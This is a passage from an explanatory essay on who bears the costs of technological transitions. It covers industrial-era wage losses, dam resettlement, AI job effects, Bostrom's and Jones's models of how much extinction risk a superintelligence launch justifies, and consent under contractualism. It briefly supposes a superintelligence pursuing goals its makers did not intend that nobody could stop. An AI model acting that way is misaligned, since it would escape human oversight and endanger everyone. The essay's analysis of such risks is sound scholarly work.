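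Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes the size of the pause. In newer data, output per worker rose by about 16% between 1770 and 1820 and workers' purchasing power by about 12%, a small gap that later widened for a time. Crafts also finds that labour's share of national income hardly changed. That share could hold steady while workers' living standards rose slowly because the prices of things workers made, such as cotton cloth, were falling relative to the prices of things they bought. Crafts estimates that the period's rapid population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter in an earlier economy.

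Other historians are more optimistic about wages. Gregory Clark's estimates imply that wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, and those of Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf imply that they rose by 35%. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf use payments to workers hired by the year, because historians who start from daily wages have to guess how many days people worked. Allen and Crafts prefer the lower figures.

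Even if the optimists are right about the average, some groups lost a great deal. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* reports that about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8% of the population, spun yarn by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women. Machines wiped out this work within a few decades. By 1851 the new spinning factories employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of these workers were men and boys. When the government surveyed parishes in the 1830s, 14% of the 1,563 that replied had no work for women, and another third had little or only irregular work for them.

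Cheap machine-made yarn at first created well-paid work for people who wove cloth by hand at home. Then power looms arrived. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he changed his mind within two years. Acemoglu and Johnson think that prosperity became widely shared only after about 1850. A weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 64 by then. Many of the weavers who lost income therefore never shared in the gain, although their grandchildren did.

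The weavers had little chance to influence any of this. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain together over wages. In 1819 troops broke up a demonstration for political reform in Manchester, killing people in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Britain probably couldn't have industrialised without putting hand spinners and weavers out of work, but it is much harder to show that it also had to leave them destitute or deny them a vote.

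### Berger and Goulet on development

In *Pyramids of Sacrifice* (1974), the sociologist Peter Berger objected to planners who treat such losses as the normal price of development. The title compares development plans to the pyramids of ancient Mexico, where priests sacrificed people. A commentary on the website Integral World says the image represents people being subordinated to an abstraction, such as Progress, Revolution or the Nation.

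Berger's two main examples came from opposite political camps. Brazil's military government put growth first and expected its benefits to reach the poor later. The economy grew by around 10% a year from 1968 to 1973, but many Brazilians stayed hungry. Mao's China promised equality and pursued it through terror. Berger rejected both approaches and thought both governments were willing to sacrifice at least one generation for a theory about the future that nobody could prove.

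Berger asked policymakers to make two calculations instead. A "calculus of pain" counts the hunger, violence and death a policy will cause, and gives priority to avoiding them. A "calculus of meaning" covers a policy's effects on the beliefs, customs and ties that give meaning to people's lives. Suppose a government moves a fishing village to a town with better houses and a clinic. The villagers may be healthier there but still lose the work, festivals and family graves around which they had organised their lives. Berger thought people know their own world better than any visiting expert, so they should help to define the problem as well as choose among the solutions.

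The calculus of pain fits whole-path welfare evaluation, except that Berger would not let large later gains cancel severe suffering so easily. This was partly because policymakers rarely know enough to be sure that a sacrifice will work, so they should be most reluctant to choose policies that are certain to cause great suffering. One objection is that poverty also causes pain, and a cautious policy may prolong it. Berger himself became much more favourable to capitalism in *The Capitalist Revolution* (1986), after seeing several East Asian economies grow quickly and greatly reduce poverty.

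Denis Goulet, one of the founders of development ethics, admired Berger's moral courage and breadth of experience, and thought *Pyramids of Sacrifice* a very good book but too flawed to be a great one. Goulet's own book, *The Cruel Choice* (1971), had already argued that development should provide the means to live, self-respect and freedom. In his view, a community has core values it cannot give up without losing its identity, and other practices it can change quite readily. Respecting what people's lives mean to them therefore doesn't require preserving everything. The villagers might welcome the clinic and even the move, as long as they could still fish together and visit the graves.

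### People in the way of dams

Governments have forced millions of people to move for large dams. The World Commission on Dams, an independent body that the World Bank and the conservation organisation IUCN helped set up, estimated in *Dams and Development* (2000) that they had displaced between 40 and 80 million people worldwide. The range is wide partly because many governments kept poor records or left out people without legal title to their land. China's official count for 1950 to 1990 alone was about 10 million.

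The benefits were also large. By the commission's figures, dams supplied about 19% of the world's electricity and helped water at least 30% of its irrigated land. But the commissioners concluded that the harm done to secure these benefits had too often been "unacceptable and often unnecessary". Many displaced people received nothing, and many others got too little money or poor land. Planners often had not seriously considered other ways to supply the same water and power.

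In *Dams* (2007), the economists Esther Duflo and Rohini Pande studied who gained from irrigation dams in India. Governments may build dams where farming is already improving, so simply comparing districts with and without dams would be misleading. Duflo and Pande therefore used river slope, which makes some districts better sites than others, to estimate the dams' effects. Farm output rose and rural poverty fell in districts downstream of a dam. In districts with a dam, output hardly rose and poverty increased. Those who gained downstream could in principle have compensated those who lost, as the Kaldor-Hicks test requires, but evidently they had not.

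Lenders now ask for more than that. Under the World Bank's resettlement standard, in use since 2018, a borrower must try to avoid moving people. If it does move them, it must pay them enough to replace what they lose and help them restore their livelihoods to at least the earlier level. The borrower should normally pay before taking the land, and people without legal title also receive help. The International Finance Corporation, the Bank's arm for private business, has similar rules.

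These rules still leave most people without a veto. A project needs the free, prior and informed consent of Indigenous communities before it relocates them, but other households are entitled only to consultation and compensation. The sociologist Michael Cernea, who helped write the Bank's first resettlement policy, has argued that restoring a poor family's old income isn't enough and that projects should share their profits with the people they move. Rules also need enforcement, and in 2015 the Bank admitted that it had often failed to keep track of what happened to people its projects displaced.

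### Jobs in the age of AI

Historians disagree about how much we can learn about AI from these cases. Crafts thinks industrial Britain is a poor precedent for the fear that machines will take income from labour, because productivity grew slowly and labour's share of income held up. Schneider and a co-author argue that the first industrial revolution may be the only precedent on the right scale, but Schneider also regards hand spinning as an unusual case, since few technologies have replaced such a common job so completely. We therefore can't use the past cases to judge how likely AI is to cause mass unemployment. They do show that a country can grow richer for decades before people who lost their work share the gain, and that much of the harm may not have been needed for the growth.

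In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. Axios reported the figures in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment had fallen by roughly 700,000 since April 2023, while employers elsewhere in the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to hiring that never happened and name AI as one possible cause.

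The estimate has the same weakness as the comparison between Stalin and the Tsar, because it depends on extending an old trend. Many companies hired unusually large numbers of office workers in 2021 and 2022, and higher interest rates then gave them a reason to stop. AI may still have contributed to the gap, but both of these changes would produce a similar one without it.

Call-centre work is a job that chatbots can do directly. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment is 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. The fall began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave call centres find other office, sales or customer service work, usually at lower pay. The timing suggests that AI is partly responsible, but companies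 also move call centres abroad. The Philippine industry added about 60,000 contact-centre and business-process workers in 2025, according to *The Straits Times*.

Studies of individual workers come closer to isolating the effect of AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records to compare jobs by how easily AI can do them. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, even after accounting for changes that affected each company as a whole. Older workers in the same jobs saw no such fall. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found almost no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. Both studies cover a period before companies had today's far more capable AI agents, so the Danish result in particular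 may be out of date.

The gains are easier to find, though they too are uneven. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson and other colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among beginners. A call-centre worker may benefit from AI at first but later lose the job to it, much as handloom weavers prospered before the power loom replaced them. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues report that 637 British and American scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In software, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but new releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), so customers had benefited less than the rise in coding would suggest.

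Higher output doesn't guarantee higher pay. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What Can the Early Industrial Revolution Teach Us about Technology and Work* notes that automation since 1980 has lowered real wages for the workers it affected. It predicts that workers will do better if companies use AI to create new tasks for them, provided they also have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Workers in today's democracies have a better chance of compensation because they can vote and, in most cases, join unions, which most of the weavers could not, though few have had any direct say in how quickly their employers adopt AI.

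Compensation would still be difficult if most of the loss comes from hiring that never happens. A dam builder can list the households below the planned waterline and what each one owns, but nobody can list the graduates whom companies would have hired in 2026 without AI. Even the graduates can't know whether they are among them. A fund for workers who can prove that AI took their jobs would miss these people. Support open to anyone looking for work would reach them, but it would also go to many people whom AI has not harmed.

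## How much risk of catastrophe does each standard accept?

People can, with help, recover from losing their work, but superintelligence might also kill everyone if it pursued goals its makers did not intend and nobody could stop it. Developers could lower that risk by taking more time, but people would go on dying of cancer and old age in the meantime. The amount of risk worth accepting therefore depends heavily on whose lives count.

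*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) has the most detailed model that counts only people already alive. Because about 170,000 people die every day, Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. The model treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event, although companies would probably release more capable systems gradually.

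Suppose that people now alive can expect to live another 40 years. Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will cure ageing and everyone will face the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives an average of another 1,400 years of life. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is p, launching now gives each person an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below about 97%. If success brought only 60 years, perhaps because ageing turned out to be incurable, the limit on p would be about 33%.

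These limits compare launching today with never launching. A patient who prefers a very dangerous operation to no operation may still wait a month for a better surgeon, and developers can likewise wait for safer methods.

### When to stop waiting

Let m0 be the yearly risk of death before launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and m1 the yearly risk after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Suppose that safety research reduces p by a fraction r of itself each year. Waiting another year has three effects on a person's expected lifespan, each measured here as a share of the 1,400 years at stake. The chance of a failed launch falls by r × p. The person may die before the launch, which loses m0 × (1 − p), because someone who dies early misses the long life only if the launch would have succeeded. The person also gets one more year of ordinary life, which is worth 1/1,400, or m1. People should therefore wait while

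r × p > m0(1 − p) − m1

and launch once p has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). If r is 10%, the threshold is about 19%. At that level, another year of safety work would lower the risk by 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would otherwise have lived to benefit.

This is the condition behind the launch dates in Bostrom's paper. The table shows how long people should wait for various starting risks. (A fall of 10% over a whole year corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.105, which the remaining figures use.)

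| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

Bostrom's own table has 14 years instead of 31 in the top right cell, but 14 does not fit the paper's formula. Waits are longest when safety improves slowly but steadily, because fast progress soon completes the work and very slow progress means that waiting achieves little. People would launch at a 69% risk if safety work reduced the risk by only 1% a year, but at about 3% if safety work halved it every year.

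The assumed lifespan of 1,400 years, which some readers called arbitrary, makes little difference to the timing, because even a million years would raise the 19% threshold only slightly. The yearly risk of death before launch matters much more, and Bostrom's figure of 2.5% is too high for the near future. He gets it by assuming that people with 40 years left are equally likely to die in each of them, but most people alive today face little danger for decades. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's eight billion people. Using 0.8% as the yearly risk lowers the threshold from 19% to about 6%.

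Healthy young people have even more reason to wait. A 20-year-old whose yearly risk of dying is already 0.07% would gain nothing this year from a drug that kept it there. If the risk of a failed launch started at 20% and fell by 10% a year, they should wait until roughly their mid-forties, when the risk would be below 2%. Bostrom accepts that young people can wait longer, but an average across all ages doesn't show how much longer.

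Progress in ordinary medicine would also lengthen the best delay. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years with fewer deaths than ten years would bring at current rates. Bostrom considers such a breakthrough more likely if superintelligence is decades away, but does not estimate its probability. This is a serious gap, because curing ageing without superintelligence would remove most of the reason for existing people to accept the risk of building it.

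### Impatience, better lives and fear of losing

So far each year of life has counted equally, however distant. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Immediate launch is then better than never launching only if the risk of catastrophe is below about 44%, rather than 97%. The threshold for ending a wait falls from 19% to 15%.

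Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If each year were twice as good as a year now, the 15% threshold would rise to about 25%. Further improvements raise it less and less, because once the future is attractive enough, people mainly want the best chance of reaching it. If later life were infinitely good, the threshold would still be only about 34%, or 19% without discounting. Impatience therefore favours hurrying when the gain is a much better life, although it favours waiting when the gain is mainly a longer one.

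Bostrom next allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately, even though the gamble leaves their average lifespan unchanged. Bostrom therefore raises the amount of life to the power 0.74, based on research in health economics. With this adjustment, someone would want about a 60% chance of the doubled lifespan before risking death. When Bostrom adds it to the case with discounting and doubled quality of life, the threshold falls from 25% to about 20%. The adjustment is modest, and it is hard to know whether people would really be much more cautious, because nobody has ever had to choose between 40 years and 1,400.

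### A pause at the end

Safety research may not progress at a constant rate. Until someone builds a system capable of superintelligence, researchers have to work on weaker ones and hope their methods carry over. Once it exists, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it in their own work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then slower progress as the easier problems run out.

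The stopping rule shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, and six months of work on it would halve the risk. While progress is that fast, the threshold for launching is below 2%, so people should wait. If progress then slows to 10% a year, the threshold jumps to 19%. The risk is 10% by then, so they should launch at once, which makes the best pause in this case six months.

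In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is even worth speeding up the earlier stage to reach the productive one sooner. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice assumes that developers will stop when their system is most valuable to them and that the pause won't backfire, for instance by driving the work into secret military programmes.

In a further version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk could be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. But these tests usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and a 19% threshold is of little use to someone who can't tell whether the system's risk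 is above or below it.

### Who should want to hurry?

The best launch date differs from person to person. For someone with ten years left, the simple rule gives a maximum acceptable risk of catastrophe of about 48%. The sick and the very poor also have less to lose if the launch fails, so Bostrom expects them to favour an earlier date than people who are comfortable and secure.

Many philosophers hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours launching sooner, because the people who gain most from speed often have the strongest claim to help. People in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

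The argument depends on how age affects who counts as badly off. On one view, a person who dies before about 70 misses out on a full life, while living much longer adds little. The young would then have the strongest claim, and because a failed launch would threaten their chance of a full life, the best date would be considerably later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which successful superintelligence might remove. Many old people value more life even now. In a study Bostrom cites of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

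The prioritarian case also requires the benefits to reach the worst off, and Bostrom's paper sets aside the question of who gets them. If a poor farmer could expect only 20 extra years from a successful launch, because the best treatments went to the rich, the farmer's threshold would be about 6% instead of 19%. Priority for the worst off would then favour a delay, unless governments could first guarantee access to the treatments.

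### The same rule for humanity's survival

An impersonal view that aims above all to avoid existential catastrophe can use the same rule with a different yearly danger. One person's death from old age does not end humanity, so m0 becomes the chance that something other than superintelligence, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity's future in a given year. Suppose that this background hazard, h, is 0.1% a year, and that a successful launch removes it for good. Humanity should then wait while

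r × p > h(1 − p)

and launch when p reaches h/(h + r). With risk falling by 10% a year, the threshold is about 1%.

Someone who starts from a 20% risk and counts only existing people would wait eight months under the basic rule, while someone trying to protect humanity's long-term survival would wait about 29 years. Both thresholds are illustrative because nobody knows the background hazard or how fast safety work will reduce the risk. If safety work cut the risk by only 1% a year, the impersonal threshold would be about 9%.

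| What counts, with risk falling by 10% a year | Launch when the risk reaches |
|---|---|
| Existing people, 1,400 years if all goes well | 19% |
| The same, with 3% discounting | 15% |
| The same, with later life also twice as good | 25% |
| The same, with risk aversion as well | About 20% |
| Existing people, only 60 years if all goes well | 6% |
| Humanity's survival, 0.1% yearly background hazard | 1% |

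An endpoint-only evaluator belongs in the last row. A whole-path evaluator who counts everyone who will ever live very nearly belongs there too, for the reason that led Bostrom to put safety ahead of speed in 2003. A whole-path evaluator who counts only existing people belongs in one of the other rows. Concern for the people who live through a transition can therefore favour speed, even though concern for the long run favours delay.

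Bostrom cites a 2021 model that makes the impersonal calculation in much the same way. It assumes that success allows humanity to achieve its full potential and that nothing before then matters except surviving to reach it. In the same analysis, a government that feared a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war would launch AI once the risk of failure fell to about 9%. Suppose a new safety technique cut that risk from 15% to 8%. The government would then launch, exposing humanity to an 8% risk at once instead of waiting for the risk to fall to 1%. Safety research could therefore make a catastrophe more likely if it encouraged a launch without making it safe.

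### Wealth, longer lives and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth. In the first of two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Because the percentage gain in consumption is ten times the percentage risk of extinction, another year of AI is worth having as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times yearly consumption.

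How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, which economists call log utility, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists measure how fast the benefits of money fade with a coefficient that is 1 for log utility, and they often assume a higher one. With a coefficient of 2, people should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should not start in either case, because the break-even value of life would be five times consumption and life is already worth six times consumption.

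With a coefficient of 2, wellbeing also has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, an average American is already at 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even unlimited wealth would add only a sixth. If the alternative is to stay at today's income, that gain justifies at most a one-in-seven risk of catastrophe, or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver about half of the gain anyway, which reduces the acceptable risk to 7%.

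In Jones's second model, extinction is a single gamble at the start, and AI can save lives as well as create wealth. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. Halving mortality means lowering the yearly chance of death from 1% to 0.5%.

| If AI succeeds | Close to log utility | Coefficient of 2 | Coefficient of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 5% | 2% |
| 10% growth and half the mortality | 57% | 29% | 27% |
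| Unlimited wealth | 93% | 7% | 3% |
| Unlimited wealth and half the mortality | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Unless utility is close to logarithmic, doubling people's lifespan justifies far more risk than making them infinitely rich. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, and we can compare them directly with the years that extinction would take away. This supports Bostrom's view that longer life is the main reason for existing people to accept a large risk. However, Jones's coefficient describes how people value money, while Bostrom's risk aversion concerns years of life. In Jones's model, only discounting reduces the value of additional years.

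One of Jones's results seems to contradict the 1% threshold for humanity's survival. Caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but raises it to about 90% if AI also halves mortality. Jones explains this by imagining a world where a fixed number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the population in every later century, and a utilitarian would accept a 50% risk of extinction for that. But if the planet can support only so many people, longer lives mean fewer births, so the population does not double and most of the gain disappears. Jones also assumes that society has only one chance to adopt the AI, whereas a society that could wait might get the longer lives later at a much lower risk.

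A later extension, Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), adds both pauses for safety work and the growth that would happen without AI. Growth without AI weakens the case for a gamble, since people who wait still become richer. Houlden corrected the results in August 2025, after finding that the original code could miss the best length of pause. In the corrected results, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

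Someone can accept a high risk when waiting is the only way to reduce it and still support spending heavily to reduce it faster. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, calculates that even if future generations counted for nothing, spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most of the cases considered. The figure is 15.8% in the main case, which assumes a 1% risk over ten years, half of which spending could remove. How much each dollar would reduce the risk is largely a guess, and Jones finds that spending isn't worthwhile if the risk is low and the money does little to reduce it.

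Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more to guard against catastrophes. In the timing model, this spending would raise r and so lower the risk at which people should launch.

### What the timing model leaves out

In online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that his 97% figure is only the level of risk up to which an immediate launch raises life expectancy, given the paper's assumptions. He was replying to critics who had read it as permission to risk everyone's life, and he said it does not make such a risk acceptable. The paper also cautions that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom adds that he had originally planned to include an impersonal analysis but might never complete it.

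The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this a "deniability clause" and argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first. Bostrom is right that a philosopher can explore a view without endorsing it, and the abstract states plainly which view the paper adopts. But the comparison with surgery is memorable enough that people may repeat it without that condition. It makes sense only for people who would otherwise die and who have no stake in humanity's survival beyond their own lives.

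Another objection is that the simple model doesn't distinguish between risking extinction and killing part of humanity for certain. Bostrom says in a footnote that p can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model then gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the second plan monstrous, but anyone who cares about humanity's future has reason to think the first even worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild. Jones's models also treat a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this and accept less risk.

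Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to advance, even when the outcomes are the same. A lottery of deaths would also leave people with extremely unequal lives. Both points are reasonable, but they appeal to process and fairness, which the model doesn't measure. Someone who rejects the killing plan for these reasons can't use the model's thresholds alone to decide whether to launch.

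The model also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome. Bostrom notes that a failed launch might not kill everyone, which could make an even higher risk of failure acceptable. But human or artificial rulers could mistreat the survivors for centuries. If 1,400 years of such mistreatment were as bad as 1,400 years of success would be good, the highest acceptable risk of failure for an immediate launch would fall from 97% to about 49%.

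The calculation gives no weight to children who have not yet been conceived. They count from birth, so a child born in 2030 counts fully in a decision made in 2031 but not at all in one made in 2026. Existing people may care about those children. Bostrom thinks the effects of concern for relatives roughly cancel out, because grandparents who would delay for their grandchildren's sake are matched by young people who would hurry for their parents' sake. Haggstrom points out that this covers only relatives who are already alive. Many people also want humanity to continue after they die, and nobody has an equally strong opposite wish that would cancel this out.

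Even a limited concern of this kind makes a large difference. Suppose people care about humanity's survival, apart from their own, as much as they care about all the extra life that everyone now alive stands to gain. Weighting the two versions of the stopping rule equally then gives a threshold of about 11% for a launch today, compared with 19% when only existing people count. If people care ten times as much about humanity's survival, the threshold is about 3%. In reply to similar objections, Bostrom said that voters and governments in practice give much more weight to current citizens than to people in the distant future. That is true of most public spending, but people can give distant generations little weight and still regard the end of humanity as a far greater loss than their own deaths.

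Haggstrom expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and would find the question absurd. This is a guess about public opinion, and someone with a terminal illness might well answer differently. Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss whether people have consented to the risk. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that working out the trade-offs can inform the decision no matter who should make it, just as a patient who has the final say on surgery still wants to know the odds. Unlike a patient who refuses surgery, however, a person who refused the risk of superintelligence would still die if someone else's launch failed.

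## Does it matter who decides and whether people agree?

Whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, unlike a patient who accepts a dangerous operation and risks only their own. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, but AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

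Physicists on the Manhattan Project faced a similar choice. They thought it very unlikely that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, but the three who studied the question still called further work "highly desirable". The project went ahead with the test in July 1945. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Someone who judges only by results can therefore find nothing wrong with the decision, but someone who cares about process can still ask what gave a secret weapons project the right to make it.

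### What the seized route takes away

If people live as well after a small group seizes control as they would have after a transition they agreed to, any objection to the seizure has to rest on something other than how well they live.

Suppose a stranger secretly takes over a woman's bank account for forty years. The stranger pays her bills on time, invests her savings as well as she would have, and hands the account back in perfect order. She has lost no money, but she can object that the decisions were hers to make. Others must respect her right to control the account even when ignoring it would do her no harm. If she had asked the stranger to manage the account, the same payments would have wronged nobody. As with Nozick's historical principles, whether she was wronged depends on what actually happened, so she must actually have asked.

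Governments can't work entirely by individual consent, because someone who voted against a tax still has to pay it. They need legitimate authority, a right to decide for people who disagree. Supporters of democracy usually trace this right to the procedure, since the taxpayer had an equal vote, can campaign for repeal and can take the government to court. The rulers who seized power offer none of this. Their subjects may have good reasons to follow a sensible policy, but the fact that these rulers chose it isn't one of them. Governing well doesn't remove this complaint. Holding an honest referendum in the second year, and leaving if they lost, would remove much of it from then on, though whether anything could make up for the seizure itself is a separate question.

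Human rights law protects people against some of these wrongs, but it applies poorly to private AI companies. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the right to life to the danger that AI could kill everyone, and notes that the ban on taking life covers only agents of the state. A private company's victims would depend on governments to regulate it. The same right can also count in favour of AI, since UNESCO has encouraged states to use the technology against disease outbreaks.

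### Prospects beforehand or complaints afterwards

People impose small risks on one another every day without asking, for example by driving. Contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, offers a test of which risks are acceptable. Under this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for general behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them personally, and they can't add their objections together. Rejecting a principle is also unreasonable when every alternative would burden someone else much more.

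Contractualists disagree about when to assess people's objections. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects beforehand, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of an injury counts a hundredth as much as a certain injury. Ex post contractualists consider the position of whoever ends up harmed, and count that harm in full even if nobody yet knows who the person will be.

*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) describes a case where the two views give different answers. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can clear it, but you would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury from the mine. Each labourer has a one in a hundred chance of being injured, and that prospect is only a tenth as bad as your certain pneumonia. On the ex ante view, you may therefore leave the mine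 there. On the ex post view, you must clear it, because the labourer who is injured will have a complaint ten times as strong as yours.

In another case, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and they must all receive the same vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would leave each child either fully healthy or, with a 1 in 1,000 chance, dead, so about a thousand would die.

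| Case | Prospects beforehand | Complaint of whoever is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Unexploded mine | Stay in bed | Clear the mine |
| Vaccines | Use the one that kills about 1,000 | Use the one that paralyses a leg |
| Painful medical experiments on a few people picked at random | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Air travel, when falling parts will injure a few people below | Allowed | Forbidden |

Most people would side with the ex ante view on the vaccines and air travel, and with the ex post view on the mine and the experiments. Suikkanen therefore proposes a compromise that counts the harm people actually suffer but also lets them object to the risks they had to live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting a complaint only when the risk is objective, not when people merely don't know what will happen. The mine is already somewhere in the field, so the labourer whose path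 crosses it arguably never faced a 1% risk. He only seemed to because nobody knew where the mine was.

In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) argues that the ex ante view also treats victims callously. In one example, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury from falling debris. One of them, an Amish farmer called Jeb, loses an arm. If fair compensation for an arm were $1 million, the ex ante view could justify paying each person $1 for the risk, which would leave Jeb with $1. Endörfer thinks society owes Jeb compensation for the arm. On the ex post view, guaranteeing that compensation could make air travel acceptable.

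### A risk to everyone alive

Suppose that launching superintelligence today has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people and would otherwise cure most diseases. Waiting ten years would reduce the risk to 1%. A healthy 20-year-old can object that an immediate launch adds four percentage points to her risk of dying. A cancer patient with two years to live can object that waiting takes away a 95% chance of a cure. On the ex ante view, the patient's objection is far stronger. Because this view doesn't add different people's objections together, the patient's objection would remain stronger even if everyone else on Earth were healthy and wanted to wait.

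The ex post view is usually stricter about risk, but what it implies here depends on how one defines a foreseeable harm. Endörfer gives two tests and treats them as equivalent. A harm to one of n people is foreseeable if each faces a chance of roughly 1/n, or if it is almost certain that someone will suffer it. The tests give similar answers for plane debris because the accidents are separate. They give opposite answers for an AI catastrophe that kills everyone or no one, because each person's 5% risk is far above one in eight billion, yet there is a 95% chance that nobody dies. The first test lets the 20-year-old object to her death in full, and since she would lose more years than the patient, her objection probably outweighs his or hers. Under the second test, she may have to discount her objection, and the patient's again outweighs it.

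Contractualism therefore doesn't automatically favour caution about AI. The 20-year-old has two better replies. First, Scanlon's followers also let people object to how they are treated, apart from the effects. She can say that the developers would be endangering her life, whereas nobody caused the patient's disease. Second, she can propose a different principle, such as waiting while governments pay for a much larger effort to treat cancer by other means. If that effort had a good chance of saving the patient, the patient's objection to waiting would be much weaker.

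Compensation helps less here than it does with aircraft, because after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but bears her share of the risk. They think fairness requires that she also receive a share of the benefits if things go well. That promise would improve her prospects before the outcome is known, but she would still get nothing if the gamble harmed her, and nobody would have asked her whether she wanted to take it.

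Giving everyone a veto is impractical because, as Häggström explains, it would in effect ban any project that affects many people. Anything less, however, leaves some people exposed to risks they rejected. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. Such consent would also have to cover the whole series of AI model launches. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. If companies instead took a separate 2% risk with each new model, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 models.

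### Pivotal acts

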